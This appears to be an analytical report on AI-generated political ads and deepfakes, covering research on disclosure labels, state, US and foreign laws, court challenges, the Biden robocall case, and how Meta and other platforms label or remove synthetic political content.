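A disclosure label is meant to help people discount what they see, but its effect depends on the kind of content. A written argument can be just as good whoever or whatever wrote it. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policy. Some participants were told that an AI had written the message, some that a human expert had, and others got no label. The messages moved opinion by almost ten points on average, and the labels made no significant difference, although nearly everyone believed them.

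Unlike an argument, a video of a confession matters only as evidence, so it should count for nothing once the viewer knows it is fake. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (2026), Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky showed people a deepfake of someone admitting to a crime or a moral offence. Many participants still treated the person as guilty after an explicit warning, including participants who said they believed the warning.

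The three experiments had fewer than 700 participants in all, and Clark and Lewandowsky accept that their framing of the task may explain part of the result. People asked to judge someone's guilt may assume the video is relevant because the researchers chose to show it. The finding still gives reason not to expect much from small, brief labels, since participants got a clear statement before the video began, whereas the label on the Talarico ad shrank and faded after three seconds.

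Labels do affect how viewers respond. A study for the American Association of Political Consultants' foundation, described by FiftyPlusOne, put AI disclaimers on a mix of real and fake videos. Viewers paid closer attention to videos with noticeable disclaimers, but trusted them less and were less receptive to the message. So the labels reduced trust in general rather than helping people tell true from false. A campaign that used AI to fix the lighting in an honest ad could lose about as much trust as one that used it to invent a speech.

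### Why a campaign would rather not disclose

In *Artificial Intelligence Disclaimers in Political Ads Backfire on Candidates* (2024), New York University researchers led by Scott Babwah Brennen showed about a thousand people ads from fictional candidates, with or without an AI label. The label lowered ratings of the candidate who ran the ad. The sponsor of an attack ad is therefore penalized for honest disclosure, while the label does no further harm to the target.

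A sponsor loses some support every time it labels AI content, but if it hides its use of AI, it loses support only when somebody exposes it. A sponsor therefore does better to hide its use of AI whenever the chance of exposure, multiplied by the support it would lose if exposed, is less than the support it would lose from a label. For illustration, if a label lost a campaign two points and exposure lost it five, the campaign would do better to hide its use of AI unless it thought the risk of exposure was above 40 per cent.

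This fits the Wesleyan Media Project's finding that most AI ads in 2026 had no disclaimer, although there are other possible explanations, such as carelessness. A legal requirement to label AI content helps only if violators lose more by breaking it than they would by complying.

The penalty would probably be smaller for real candidates than for fictional ones. Participants knew almost nothing else about the fictional candidates, so a label could weigh heavily in their judgement, whereas Texans in October already knew a good deal about Ken Paxton.

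### Whether deception costs the deceiver

Whether deceptive AI content benefits a party also depends on how much being found out harms it, and the best available evidence suggests the harm is small. Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke tested what Americans thought of a party after learning how it had used AI. Respondents regarded deceptive uses as clear violations of the rules of fair campaigning, yet the party's favourability didn't fall significantly among either its supporters or its opponents. Support for stricter regulation did rise, including support for a ban on AI development.

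If a campaign can expect no penalty when its use of AI is exposed, it does better to hide that use than to label it, however likely exposure is. The fear of voter backlash that kept campaigns cautious in 2024 was therefore probably exaggerated. If deception leads to stricter rules, they would hurt AI developers and campaigns that would have used the technology honestly.

This finding has limits. People's feelings about a party are long-held and hard to change, so one news item about its advertising may have little effect. A new candidate has less protection. Respondents also learned about the deception once, in a survey, rather than through a week of hostile coverage. A penalty too small for an experiment to detect could still matter in a close race.

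The 2026 midterm results don't show whether AI ads help or hurt a campaign. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reports that Republican strategists were still learning how to use AI in ads after "bruising" losses. Republicans had paid for most of the AI ads, but they may have lost seats for unrelated reasons, and they might have lost more without the ads.

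Politicians may also gain from other people's deception. In *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, Walker (2026) describes experts' concern that voters will doubt genuine material as well as believe fakes. In *The Liar's Dividend* (2025), Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested how a politician could exploit such doubt. In five experiments, more than 15,000 Americans learned of a real scandal involving a politician, who in some versions falsely called the story misinformation. When participants read about the scandal, the false denial won back support and worked better than apologising or saying nothing. It didn't work when they saw the scandal on video.

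Video may not remain an exception. The experiments took place before convincing AI video was cheap, when "the video is fake" was a much less plausible excuse. By 2026, anyone who had seen a few campaign deepfakes knew that a convincing video could be fake, and a politician caught on camera could exploit that. Repeating the video experiment now would show whether the exception still holds.

### The same fake from a different sender

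These studies mostly vary the message, its format or its label. Gallegos and colleagues came closest to varying the sender, but they compared an AI with a human policy expert. For legitimate institutions, comparing an official source with an anonymous one matters more, and the experiments above don't show how much an official name adds to a fake's effect.

Researchers could directly test the effect of an official source by showing participants an altered photograph, such as an arrest picture with added tears, and randomly assigning whether it appears to come from a government account or an unknown one. Other participants would see the genuine photograph from the same two accounts. Without this comparison, researchers couldn't tell whether an official name makes people worse at spotting fakes or just more willing to believe any photograph. They would also need to analyze the results by party,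 since a White House post may reassure one party's supporters and alarm the other's.

In 1951 Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss had students read identical articles attributed to either trustworthy or untrustworthy sources. Articles attributed to trustworthy sources changed more opinions at first, but four weeks later the difference had disappeared, apparently because the students remembered the claims better than the sources. If altered photographs work the same way, an official name would help a fake get believed and shared mainly in the first few days, and researchers who questioned people only once would miss how quickly that advantage fades.

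## What the law forbids, permits and exempts

The law can punish a campaign for hiding its use of AI even if voters don't. In the United States, Congress has left this to the states. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* reports that 31 states have passed laws on such content. By August 2026, courts had blocked California's and Hawaii's, leaving 29 in effect, according to Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections* (2026).

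### Labels, bans and time windows

Most states that regulate election deepfakes let campaigns publish them with a disclosure label. Seventeen of the first 20 states to pass such laws chose labels, according to R Street Institute's *Update on 2025 State Legislation to Regulate Election Deepfakes* (2025). Axios lists bans only in Minnesota, Texas and Maryland. MultiState adds Oregon, but officials there treat their law as a disclosure rule. California's disclosure law, AB 2355, requires political committees to include the words "Ad generated or substantially altered using artificial intelligence", according to WashU Law's *Political Media*. In addition to a label, Colorado requires the file's metadata to record which tool made the deepfake and when.

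More than half of the laws apply only for a set period before an election, most often 90 days. For the general election on 3 November 2026, a 90-day window opened on 5 August, ten weeks after the Wesleyan Media Project published its first count of AI ads. These windows also apply before primaries, so some of the ads in that count would still have needed a label.

The laws typically exempt news organisations, online platforms and content that a reasonable viewer would recognise as satire. Some states require proof that the sponsor meant to deceive, while others penalise anyone who should have known that the content was fake. State officials and the candidate targeted by an unlawful ad can often go to court over it, according to Pluribus News' *Midterms put deepfake election laws to test*.

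Reuters reported that many of the laws bind campaigns but not ordinary social media users. A party committee may therefore have to label a clip that an anonymous supporter can post unlabeled. The laws do very little outside elections. The White House's altered picture of Nekima Levy Armstrong didn't concern a candidate or a vote, and the federal rule against covert propaganda applies only when the source is hidden.

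### How the Talarico ads escaped the Texas ban

Texas passed the first of these laws in June 2019, according to the dates in Public Citizen's *Tracker*. The law makes it a misdemeanour to publish a deepfake video within 30 days of an election in order to harm a candidate or influence the result. For the November 2026 election, the ban began on 4 October, months after the NRSC released its Talarico video (11 March) and Citizens for Sanity released its ads (June).

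A short ban suits the danger Public Citizen warns about, that a deepfake could appear days or hours before an election, with no time for anyone to debunk it. Talarico, by contrast, had almost eight months to answer the NRSC. But the ban does nothing about an impression that a campaign builds over the whole year. Zelly Martin, who studies communication at the University of Tampa, told Tuquero that much of the damage would already have happened by the time the ban began.

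Even in October, a prosecutor might have struggled to bring a case over the NRSC's video, because the Texas statute requires an intent to deceive. The committee could have pointed to the video's label and its real quotations.

### Complaints in four states

New York requires campaigns to disclose their use of AI. In May 2026 the campaign of Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor, posted an AI cartoon of Governor Kathy Hochul and Mayor Zohran Mamdani in the style of *South Park*. The campaign denied breaking the law but added a disclaimer after reporters from City & State (2026) asked about it. In August the state's Democrats filed a complaint about Blakeman's AI ads (Hughes, *Democrats file complaint over Blakeman's AI-generated campaign ads*, 2026).

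In September, the Associated Press reported that state laws hadn't stopped campaigns from leaving out disclosures. *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms* (Goldin, 2026) opens with a 43-second Blakeman ad in which AI-generated versions of Hochul and Mamdani walk through a park. Small text names Blakeman's campaign as the sponsor throughout, but the ad never mentions AI. *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI-generated political ads* (Franz and Ridout, 2026) links missing disclosures to the patchwork of state laws. The patchwork probably explains many missing disclosures, but not the one in Blakeman's ad, since New York has a disclosure rule.

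Oregon's disclosure law covers depictions that a reasonable person would take for a real individual's appearance, speech or conduct, and violations can bring a fine of up to $10,000. State officials are applying it to Jonathan Lockwood, who lost a Republican congressional primary in May. One of his unlabelled videos shows the governor with glowing red eyes, tormenting children beside a statue of a winged goat. *Over-the-top AI campaign ads will test Oregon disclosure law* (VanderHart, 2026) reports that Lockwood denies any violation and cites the exemption for satire. That defence is good because hardly anyone could think the scene was real.

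In a second Oregon case, a political action committee called Don't Rank Julia posted a picture of Julia Brim-Edwards, a candidate for county chair. It resembles a frame from a 2023 television interview, except that she looks older and greyer and is scowling. The metadata reads "made with Google AI", according to OPB's *Did a Multnomah County opposition campaign violate state AI disclosure law?* (2026). A leading donor to the committee said the volunteer who designed its website had used Photoshop, not AI. The committee took the picture off its website but at first left it on Instagram. This case is a better test of the law than Lockwood's goat, because voters could easily mistake the picture for a real but unflattering photograph.

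Rivals often bring these cases. The person who complained about the Brim-Edwards picture had donated to her campaign. Santos reported in *Republican-backed PAC accused of violating Washington AI ad law* (2026) that Democrats accused a Republican-backed group of breaking the state's AI ad law with a mailer that shows a state Senate candidate burning someone's pants. A rival's complaint can be justified, but officials need time to separate valid complaints from tactical ones, and people may vote before officials decide.

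Maryland's year-round law took effect in June. By early November, its election board had received five complaints and found one violation, an ad that gave the wrong election date. WCBM's *Maryland election officials report few AI deepfakes, but law has limits* (2026) reports that the board can act only on falsehoods about voting procedures, results or voting rights, and sends other complaints to the state prosecutor. One complaint was about a Republican candidate for governor who posted a fake picture of a primary opponent embracing the Democratic incumbent. The maximum penalty is five years in prison or a $5,000 fine. Candace Turitto, who directs a political analytics program at the University of Maryland, said some campaigns might think a misleading ad is worth that risk.

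### The free-speech case and the reply

California passed a much broader law, AB 2839, but lost a legal challenge to it. The law covered deceptive content likely to harm a candidate or undermine confidence in an election, and let anyone who received such content sue. The challengers included the satirical website The Babylon Bee and Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody ad with a synthetic version of Kamala Harris's voice.

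Judge John Mendez accepted that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes. But the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) found several faults in the law:

- It punished fakes that hurt a candidate but not fakes that helped one, which amounts to discrimination by viewpoint.
- It let candidates publish deepfakes of themselves, and broadcasters air deceptive content, if they added a disclaimer, while other speakers faced stricter rules.
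- California hadn't shown that milder remedies, such as defamation suits, fact-checking or a narrower law, would fail.
- The required label could fill the whole screen of a parody video and "would kill the joke".
- The wording was so vague that the state's own lawyer wouldn't say whether it covered the Harris parody.

So the judge struck down the law partly because it was more lenient towards some speakers with recognised standing. The judge also struck down AB 2655, which required platforms to remove reported election deepfakes. The Denver Gazette's *Court sides with Musk, X on California law restricting election-related AI deepfakes* explains that AB 2655 conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. Law professor Eric Goldman (2024) had criticised both California laws as overbroad and vague.

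The AB 2839 order formally protects only the named challengers, but its reasoning would apply to anyone. It didn't concern AB 2355, which requires political committees to label their AI ads.

California replied that its law covered only content presented as an authentic record. Its expert argued that deepfakes stay in people's minds and spread too fast for governments to counter. The experiments in which people kept treating someone as guilty after a clear warning support the first claim. Defamation suits are also a weak substitute for such a law, because they rarely finish before an election, and a suit over real quotations in a synthetic voice would be hard to win.

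Even so, the case against AB 2839 is stronger. The law would have required officials and courts to guess which jokes might lose a politician votes, and would have let any viewer sue. A narrower law could avoid much of this by treating flattering and hostile fakes alike, requiring no label on obvious satire, and letting only the impersonated person sue. It could still cover an ad like the one in which Jon Ossoff appears to mock farmers.

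A labeling rule for political parties is also easier to defend than one for comedians. American courts have long allowed laws that make political ads name their sponsors. Judge Mendez rejected that comparison, but in a case that satirists had brought. A party committee buying television time would find it harder to argue that a label ruins its creative work.

Minnesota's ban on election deepfakes has survived so far, though no appeals court has ruled on whether it is constitutional. The law makes it a crime to share a realistic deepfake without the subject's consent, close to an election, in order to injure a candidate or influence the result. A state or local candidate who breaks it also forfeits the nomination or office.

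Kohls challenged this law too, along with Mary Franson, a state legislator who had reposted the Harris video without its parody label. In February 2026 a federal appeals court refused to block the law while the case continues. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026), the court found that Kohls had no standing to sue because a video labelled as parody isn't a deepfake under the statute. It found that Franson had standing but had waited 16 months to sue over a law she had voted for.

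In a petition for a rehearing, the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (2026) objected that the word "parody" was in the video's title, not in the video, and that the statute has no exception for such titles. The objection is fair, because on the court's reading a video can be lawful when its maker posts it and criminal when somebody else shares it without the title.

### Federal rules and the threat to state laws

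No federal law deals specifically with AI in political ads, but an older statute bars candidates and their agents from fraudulently presenting themselves as speaking for an opponent in a way that damages the opponent. In September 2024 the Federal Election Commission, which enforces campaign finance law, rejected a petition for new rules on AI and instead issued an interpretive rule confirming that the statute applies whatever technology a campaign uses.

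This ban is of limited help because it covers only candidates and people working for them. The Progress 2028 website posed as Kamala Harris's side, but an outside group ran it. The NRSC isn't a candidate either, and it put its own name on the Talarico video.

Some federal politicians have tried to remove the state rules without replacing them. A 2025 budget bill would have barred states for ten years from regulating AI models, but the Senate removed that provision by 99 votes to 1, according to Ballotpedia's *State of Deepfake Legislation 2025 Annual Report* (2025). That December, President Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order can't repeal those laws, but it can make them expensive to defend. Public Citizen, which campaigns for deepfake laws, says the administration and some Republicans in Congress are still trying to override state AI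 laws. House Democrats told Axios they would push a federal law on election deepfakes if they regained power.

### The Biden robocall

The best-known American prosecution of a political insider over AI ended in an acquittal. The case concerned calls that thousands of voters received on 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary. A voice that sounded like President Joe Biden's used his catchphrase "What a bunch of malarkey" and encouraged them to save their vote for November.

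Steve Kramer, a political consultant, arranged the calls and paid a New Orleans magician $150 to make the recording. The magician later told NBC News about it. Kramer had worked to get Dean Phillips, Biden's challenger, onto ballots, but told Fortune (2024) that he acted alone. The law firm Perkins Coie also says Phillips was unaware of the scheme.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone services, fined Kramer $6 million in September 2024 under a law against falsifying caller ID. WBUR (2024) reported that Lingo Telecom, which transmitted the calls, agreed to pay $1 million, half of what the FCC first sought.

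New Hampshire charged Kramer with voter suppression, which carries three and a half to seven years in prison, and with impersonating a candidate. A jury acquitted him on all charges in June 2025 (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2025). Kramer admitted making the calls (Ramer, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*, 2025). The defence argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll because the national Democratic Party hadn't sanctioned it, and that Biden wasn't a candidate in it. Biden wasn't on the ballot and won through write-in votes.

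Nobody knows which argument persuaded the jurors. Both arguments depended on the primary being unusual, so the verdict is weak evidence of how a jury would treat the same call before an ordinary election. The charges were also based on older laws, because New Hampshire didn't pass its deepfake law until that August.

The case suggests that insiders are easier to catch than anonymous operators. Kramer needed a helper and a phone company, and both left evidence. But the $6 million fine was for the false caller ID, not the cloned voice. The FCC partly closed that gap in February 2024, when it ruled that AI-cloned voices count as "artificial" under existing robocall law, so callers generally need the recipient's consent.

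### Article 50 of the European AI Act

The European Union's rule applies outside elections too. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required *deployers*, meaning people and organisations that use AI for more than personal purposes, to disclose that a deepfake is artificial. The definition expressly includes public authorities. Obviously satirical or artistic deepfakes need only a discreet notice.

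Deployers must also disclose AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. A ministry that reviews an AI-drafted press release and takes responsibility for it can therefore publish it without a label. A firm that posts hundreds of AI comments through fake accounts would struggle to claim this exception, because it is hiding who is responsible.

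The main exception for the state covers uses that the law authorises to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crime. This makes sense for an undercover persona, which a label would expose. It shouldn't cover an altered arrest photograph that a ministry posts as news, because publicity doesn't help solve the crime. AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes fall outside the Act.

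A company that breaks the disclosure rule can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, and for a large firm the limit is whichever is higher. But each member country decides how far it can fine its own public bodies, so a government could have the same duty as a company and face no fine for ignoring it.

### South Korea and South Australia

South Korea bans realistic AI-made images, audio and video in election campaigning from 90 days before the vote, and requires labels before that. Offenders face up to seven years in prison or a fine of 10 to 50 million won. During those 90 days, the ban applies even if the content is labeled or its subject consents, so it also covers synthetic avatars like the one Yoon Suk-yeol's campaign used in 2022 with his approval. The ban is easy to apply, but it forbids harmless uses along with deceptive ones.

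South Australia bans electoral ads with AI depictions of people who haven't agreed to them, and requires clear labels on political ads containing AI-generated material, according to *Deepfakes are changing political campaigning for the worse* (Browne, 2026). A candidate there could lawfully use a labelled avatar of themselves, but an opponent couldn't run something like the Talarico video without the consent of the person shown, even with a large label.

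The state has also had a law against misleading political advertising for forty years. It can apply to a false claim made without AI, or to a false claim in a deepfake that the person depicted approved. Browne considers the law a success and wants a national version, which the Australian government proposed but let lapse. An American court would probably reject a similar law, since the Supreme Court has held that the Constitution protects even some deliberate lies.

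### Reviews and synthetic performers

American law is stricter about selling products. A Federal Trade Commission rule in force since October 2024 forbids businesses from writing, buying or selling reviews by people who don't exist, including AI-generated reviews. Businesses that knowingly break the rule can face civil penalties. Customers may still use AI to help write an honest review. The commission left this rule in place when it dropped its order against the writing assistant Rytr.

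Since June 2026, New York has also required advertisers to disclose *synthetic performers*, AI-made figures that look like real people but aren't recognisable as anyone in particular. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for later ones. The law doesn't apply to audio ads and has an exception for ads promoting films, games and similar works. It concerns commercial advertising, so it doesn't cover an invented resident praising a mayor.

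### Duties and exemptions compared

| Actor | Main duty | Main exemption | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| US campaign, under most state laws | Label realistic AI content, often only near an election | Recognisable satire | State officials and often the targeted candidate |
| US federal candidate or agent | Don't pose as an opponent | Independent outside groups | Federal Election Commission |
| US robocaller | Get consent for AI voices; don't falsify caller ID to deceive | Some calls to landlines need no consent | Federal Communications Commission |
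| EU company, party or public body | Disclose deepfakes | Uses the law authorises against crime | National authorities |
| South Korean campaign | No realistic AI content for 90 days before a vote | Labelled content before then | Election commission and prosecutors |
| South Australian political advertiser | Get the subject's consent and label AI content | None for labelled fakes without consent | Electoral commissioner and courts |
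| US business | No reviews from invented customers | Honest reviews written with AI help | Federal Trade Commission |
| Advertiser in New York | Disclose synthetic performers | Audio ads and some ads for creative works | State authorities |

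## How platforms treat official and paying accounts

A social media company can label or remove anyone's post at any time, whereas a state election law may cover only one kind of advertiser for 90 days. But the company may hesitate to act against governments that regulate it or campaigns that pay it.

### Labels, ads and fake accounts

Meta requires users to disclose realistic video or audio that they have digitally created or altered. It may also add its own label to a post about an important public issue if it sees a "particularly high risk of materially deceiving the public", wording quoted in the Oversight Board's March decision, *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026). Meta set up and funds the Board to hear appeals against its moderation. It must follow the Board's rulings on individual posts, but only has to reply to its recommendations within 60 days.

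Meta has three labels. "AI Info" appears when a user discloses AI, or when Meta's software finds a marker that an AI tool left in the file. As of that decision, the software could detect these markers only in still images. "High Risk" and "High Risk AI" are for posts that meet the test quoted above, and only Meta's in-house policy staff can apply them. None of the labels limits how widely Meta shows a post, but users may see a pop-up before they share a labelled one.

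The automatic check therefore covers still images, while the duty to disclose covers video and sound. A picture like the White House's altered arrest photograph could avoid both on Facebook, because whoever posted it would not have to disclose the edit and the software would not detect it if the marker was missing.

Other platforms have similar rules for ordinary posts but differ more on politics. The years show when each company introduced or changed a rule.

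| | Realistic AI in ordinary posts | Political ads | Politicians and governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Users disclose video and audio; Meta may add a label (2024) | Advertisers disclose realistic AI content (2024) | Newsworthy posts may stay up despite breaking the rules (2016) |
| YouTube and Google Ads | Creators disclose it (2024) | Advertisers disclose realistic AI content (2023) | Public-interest exceptions, open to any speaker (widened 2024) |
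| X | X may label or remove deceptively altered media (2020) | Banned in 2019, allowed again in the US in 2023 | Officials' rule-breaking posts may stay up behind a notice (2019) |
| TikTok | Creators label it (2023) | Banned (2019) | Government and party accounts can't buy ads or earn money from posts, with some exceptions for governments (2022) |

Google's and Meta's disclosure rules for ads sensibly exempt small edits such as colour correction. They rely mainly on advertisers to report that they used AI.

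All four companies ban networks of accounts that work together while hiding who runs them. Meta calls this "coordinated inauthentic behavior" and used the ban in 2022 against accounts linked to the US military. But like the American rule against covert propaganda, the ban doesn't apply to a ministry that posts a fake under its own name.

### Allowances for politicians

Meta's *Our approach to newsworthy content*, last revised in November 2024, explains when the company leaves up a post that breaks its rules. Meta weighs the public interest against the risk of harm, and says it does "not presume that any person's speech is inherently newsworthy, including politicians". Even so, politicians received 20 of the 44 allowances Meta recorded in the year to June 2025, compared with 13 of 68 three years earlier. Their share rose mainly because Meta granted far fewer allowances to everyone else. The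 policy probably matters little for deepfakes, because Meta seldom treats a misleading fake as breaking its rules.

Facebook also exempted politicians from fact-checking. Writing for the liberal watchdog Media Matters, Webb (2021) criticised the company in *Facebook still has a double standard for politicians* for keeping this exemption when it changed its newsworthiness policy. The exemption benefits politicians because a "false" rating can reduce a post's distribution. It no longer matters in the United States, since Meta announced in January 2025 that it was ending fact-checking there for all users.

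Meta gives posts from some prominent accounts an extra review before removing them, under a programme called cross-check. The Oversight Board found in 2022 that these reviews took more than five days on average. A fake that a party posted on the weekend before an election could therefore stay up until after the vote.

Advertising revenue is a fairly weak explanation for leniency. Even if Meta had received all of the $187 million spent on AI ads in the midterms, that would be about 0.1 per cent of its 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion. Meta has a larger interest in keeping people's attention. In a comment on the Oversight Board's *Public Comments Portal* (2026), the journalist Niamh McIntyre described foreign creators who earn money from Meta by posting sensational AI content about British politics. One said he made $1,500 a month from a single page, though McIntyre couldn't verify this. Legitimate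 institutions such as political parties bring Meta the same kind of attention when they post outrageous fakes.

Meta says it is lenient because voters should see what their leaders say. In 2019 Nick Clegg, then its head of global affairs, argued that the company shouldn't referee political debates. This is a serious argument against removal, because deleting a president's lie also hides from voters that the president told it.

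The argument is much weaker against labels, and Clegg later gave the best reply to it. In February 2024 he said that Meta should "help people know when photorealistic content they're seeing has been created using AI", according to Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception. A label leaves the post up, so voters can still see what their leader chose to publish and also learn that it is artificial. And if the fake shows an opponent speaking, the words in it aren't the leader's own anyway.

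Prominent people get less protection when they are the target. Meta's *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026) says that the company removes "unwanted manipulated imagery" of some people, such as private adults, but not of adult public figures. That makes sense for a president, whom people must be free to mock. But Pavlo Burdiak of Ukraine's Centre for Democracy and Rule of Law objected that the rule treats a local councillor, who may have no press office or lawyer, the same as a cabinet minister.

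### A fake Péter Magyar on Facebook

One video from Hungary shows how these rules work in practice. On 4 November 2025, a political Facebook page posted an eight-second video in which Péter Magyar, then the main opposition leader, appeared to lose his temper. According to the Oversight Board's *Board to Address AI-Generated Video of Politician Posted Before Hungarian Election* (2026), the video showed Magyar's frustration with automated campaign calls. In a comment to the Board, the European Fact-Checking Standards Network (EFCSN, 2026) instead said the video was about a leak of personal data on 200,000 supporters and activists from his party's app, a major news story that week.

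The network's Hungarian member, Lakmusz, identified the person who posted the video as István Szakács. Szakács had trained with Megafon, a group of influencers who promote Fidesz, then the governing party. In 2023 he had called himself a Megafon "team member". These ties are good evidence that the video was party-aligned, but they don't show that Fidesz ordered or paid for it.

| Date | What happened |
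|---|---|
| 4 November 2025 | The page posts the video without a label |
| 4–24 November | 209 users report it, for reasons that include fraud and hateful conduct |
| 24 November | Meta sends one report for review, and an automated decision leaves the video up |
| 12 April 2026 | Magyar's party wins the election |
| 23 April | The Oversight Board announces that it will hear an appeal from one of the users |
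| By 12 May | The poster deletes the video, and the Board drops the case |

The video had more than 100,000 views. No fact-checker had rated it when Meta made its decision, and Meta never thought the video needed a label. The company told the Board that it seemed "intended for comedic effect" and had appeared "well in advance of a critical event", meaning the election.

The defence that the video was comedy is somewhat plausible. Nearly half of its roughly 3,000 reactions were laughing ones, the gestures were exaggerated and the voice didn't sound like Magyar's. But people also laugh at real footage of a politician in a rage, so the reactions can't show how many viewers knew the video was fake. Fact-checkers at Lakmusz and its partners considered it a borderline case.

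The argument from timing is worse, because Magyar's opponents had five months to make him seem unstable, and a label added on election day wouldn't have reached people who saw the video in November. Texas's 30-day ban has the same weakness. Meta's reviews can also come too late. In the Israel-Iran case, its policy staff examined the video only after the Board had selected it, and decided that too much time had passed for a label to be relevant.

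### What the Oversight Board changed

In February 2024 Meta's Oversight Board ruled on a video that someone had edited to suggest Joe Biden was touching his granddaughter inappropriately. The original footage showed him giving her an "I voted" sticker. The Board let the edited video stay up because Meta's rule then covered only AI videos that made people appear to say things they hadn't said. But the Board called the policy "incoherent" and "confusing", according to AllSides' *Oversight Board orders Meta to label AI-edited videos of politicians* (2024).

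Meta responded in April 2024 with its largest change so far, announcing that it would label a much wider range of AI content and, from July, stop removing altered videos that broke no other rule. It could now leave up a convincing deepfake of a politician that it might once have removed, either with a label or, as in Hungary, without one.

The next decisions by Meta's Oversight Board were mostly about missing labels. Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board is fine with leaving manipulated content on Facebook* describes a November 2025 ruling on a video that paired protest footage with chants for Rodrigo Duterte, the former Philippine president, so that the crowd falsely appeared to support him. About 100,000 people saw it. Meta's software made the video less visible outside the United States and sent it to fact-checkers, who had too many posts to review. The Board agreed that the video could stay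 up but said Meta should have given it a "High Risk" label.

The March 2026 decision concerned a page that posed as a news source. Two days into the Israel-Iran war of June 2025, it posted an AI video of ruined buildings, supposedly live from the Israeli city of Haifa. The video had more than 700,000 views and six users reported it, but nobody at Meta reviewed it until the Board took up the case. When the Board asked who was behind the page, Meta investigated and disabled three administrators' accounts for abuses such as misrepresenting their identity. Disabling the accounts also removed the page.

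Meta's behaviour rules worked where its content rules hadn't, but only because the administrators had hidden or faked something about themselves. Meta would have to rely on its content rules against an openly official page. The Oversight Board asked Meta to write separate rules for AI content, detect it better and use the high-risk labels far more often. Some members also wanted Meta to show labelled fakes to fewer people.

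In September 2026 the Oversight Board ordered Meta to remove a video for the first time in this series. The decision, *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (2026), concerns a deepfake in which a Labour councillor in Scotland appears to excuse rape by refugees. The councillor and another user had reported it, but no human reviewed their reports. Meta later said the video needed no label because it was satire, had little engagement and didn't appear during an election or crisis, according to the Board's *Board to Examine AI Impersonation of British Politician* (2026).

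The Board ordered the video's removal because it was hate speech against refugees. Most members thought the lie about the councillor's views would, on its own, have justified only a "High Risk AI" label rather than removal. A minority thought the video was political speech and not hateful towards refugees as a group.

On the same day, the Board also overturned Meta's decision to leave up a fake video of a health campaigner. In *AI-Generated Video of Female Campaigner* (2026), Meta promised to comply within seven days and to review the Board's recommendations. The two decisions contained nine recommendations, according to Constantin's *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate* (2026).

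The March recommendations had made little visible difference by May, when Meta was still using the "particularly high risk" test to explain why the councillor's video needed no label. None of the 2025 and 2026 cases involved a ministry's or party's official account, so they don't show directly whether Meta treats such accounts more leniently, but the extra reviews and the fact-checking exemption make it likely that it does.

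### How often labels appear

Indicator has tested whether platforms label AI content when they should. For its first audit, published in October 2025, it made 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 of them, about a third. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own AI tools, and TikTok labelled only videos made with its own tools.

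Most platforms had improved by the second audit, Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* (March 2026). It used more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67 per cent, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 images.

These rates probably overstate how well the platforms perform, because the auditor used tools from large companies that have promised to mark their output. A consultant could instead run an open model that leaves no marker. The audits also don't compare official accounts with ordinary ones.

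### What provenance data can show

Automatic labels depend on *provenance data*, a record of where a file came from. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. Its "Content Credentials" are attached to a file and list which tool made it and how it was edited. Watermarks such as SynthID are instead part of the image itself.

Such data can identify the software used to make content, but not why someone made it. In June 2026 Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, posted a picture of what looked like a female version of James Talarico. Tuquero reports that a check with Google's Gemini found that Google AI had edited or generated most or all of the picture. That result doesn't show who made it or whether anyone took it seriously.

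The attached data is easy to lose. Mantzarlis (2025) found in *The Indicator Guide to AI labels* that saving an AI video to a laptop before uploading it to another platform removed the information that many services rely on, as did cropping. A campaign's editor could therefore erase this data by accident while assembling an ad.

Even if the data survives, the platform may not look for it. *AI disclosure on social media* (2026), by the news industry standards body IPTC, reports that Instagram recognised some images from Meta AI that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed. Meta's tool had recorded its use of AI in a field that the other platforms apparently didn't check. Andy Parsons of Adobe, who helps lead the C2PA's work, told Indicator that some platforms read the data for internal purposes without showing it to users.

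A missing label is therefore no evidence that a picture is real. Provenance data might help institutions more with genuine material, because a ministry could attach a record to an authentic photograph that anyone could check. Such records are needed because people also dismiss real media as fake. WITNESS (2026), a human rights group, says that about a third of the cases its deepfake response team has analysed involved authentic media falsely called AI-generated.

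Labels that creators add themselves can also fail. During the Hungarian campaign, fact-checkers found AI notices at the end of long captions, where readers see them only after clicking "see more". EFCSN wants Meta to add a visible label in such cases, and to label any fake that carries a reasonable risk of misleading many people. WITNESS considers labels on individual posts insufficient, because a stream of openly artificial posts can still make a view seem more popular than it is.

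### Leaving the market for political ads

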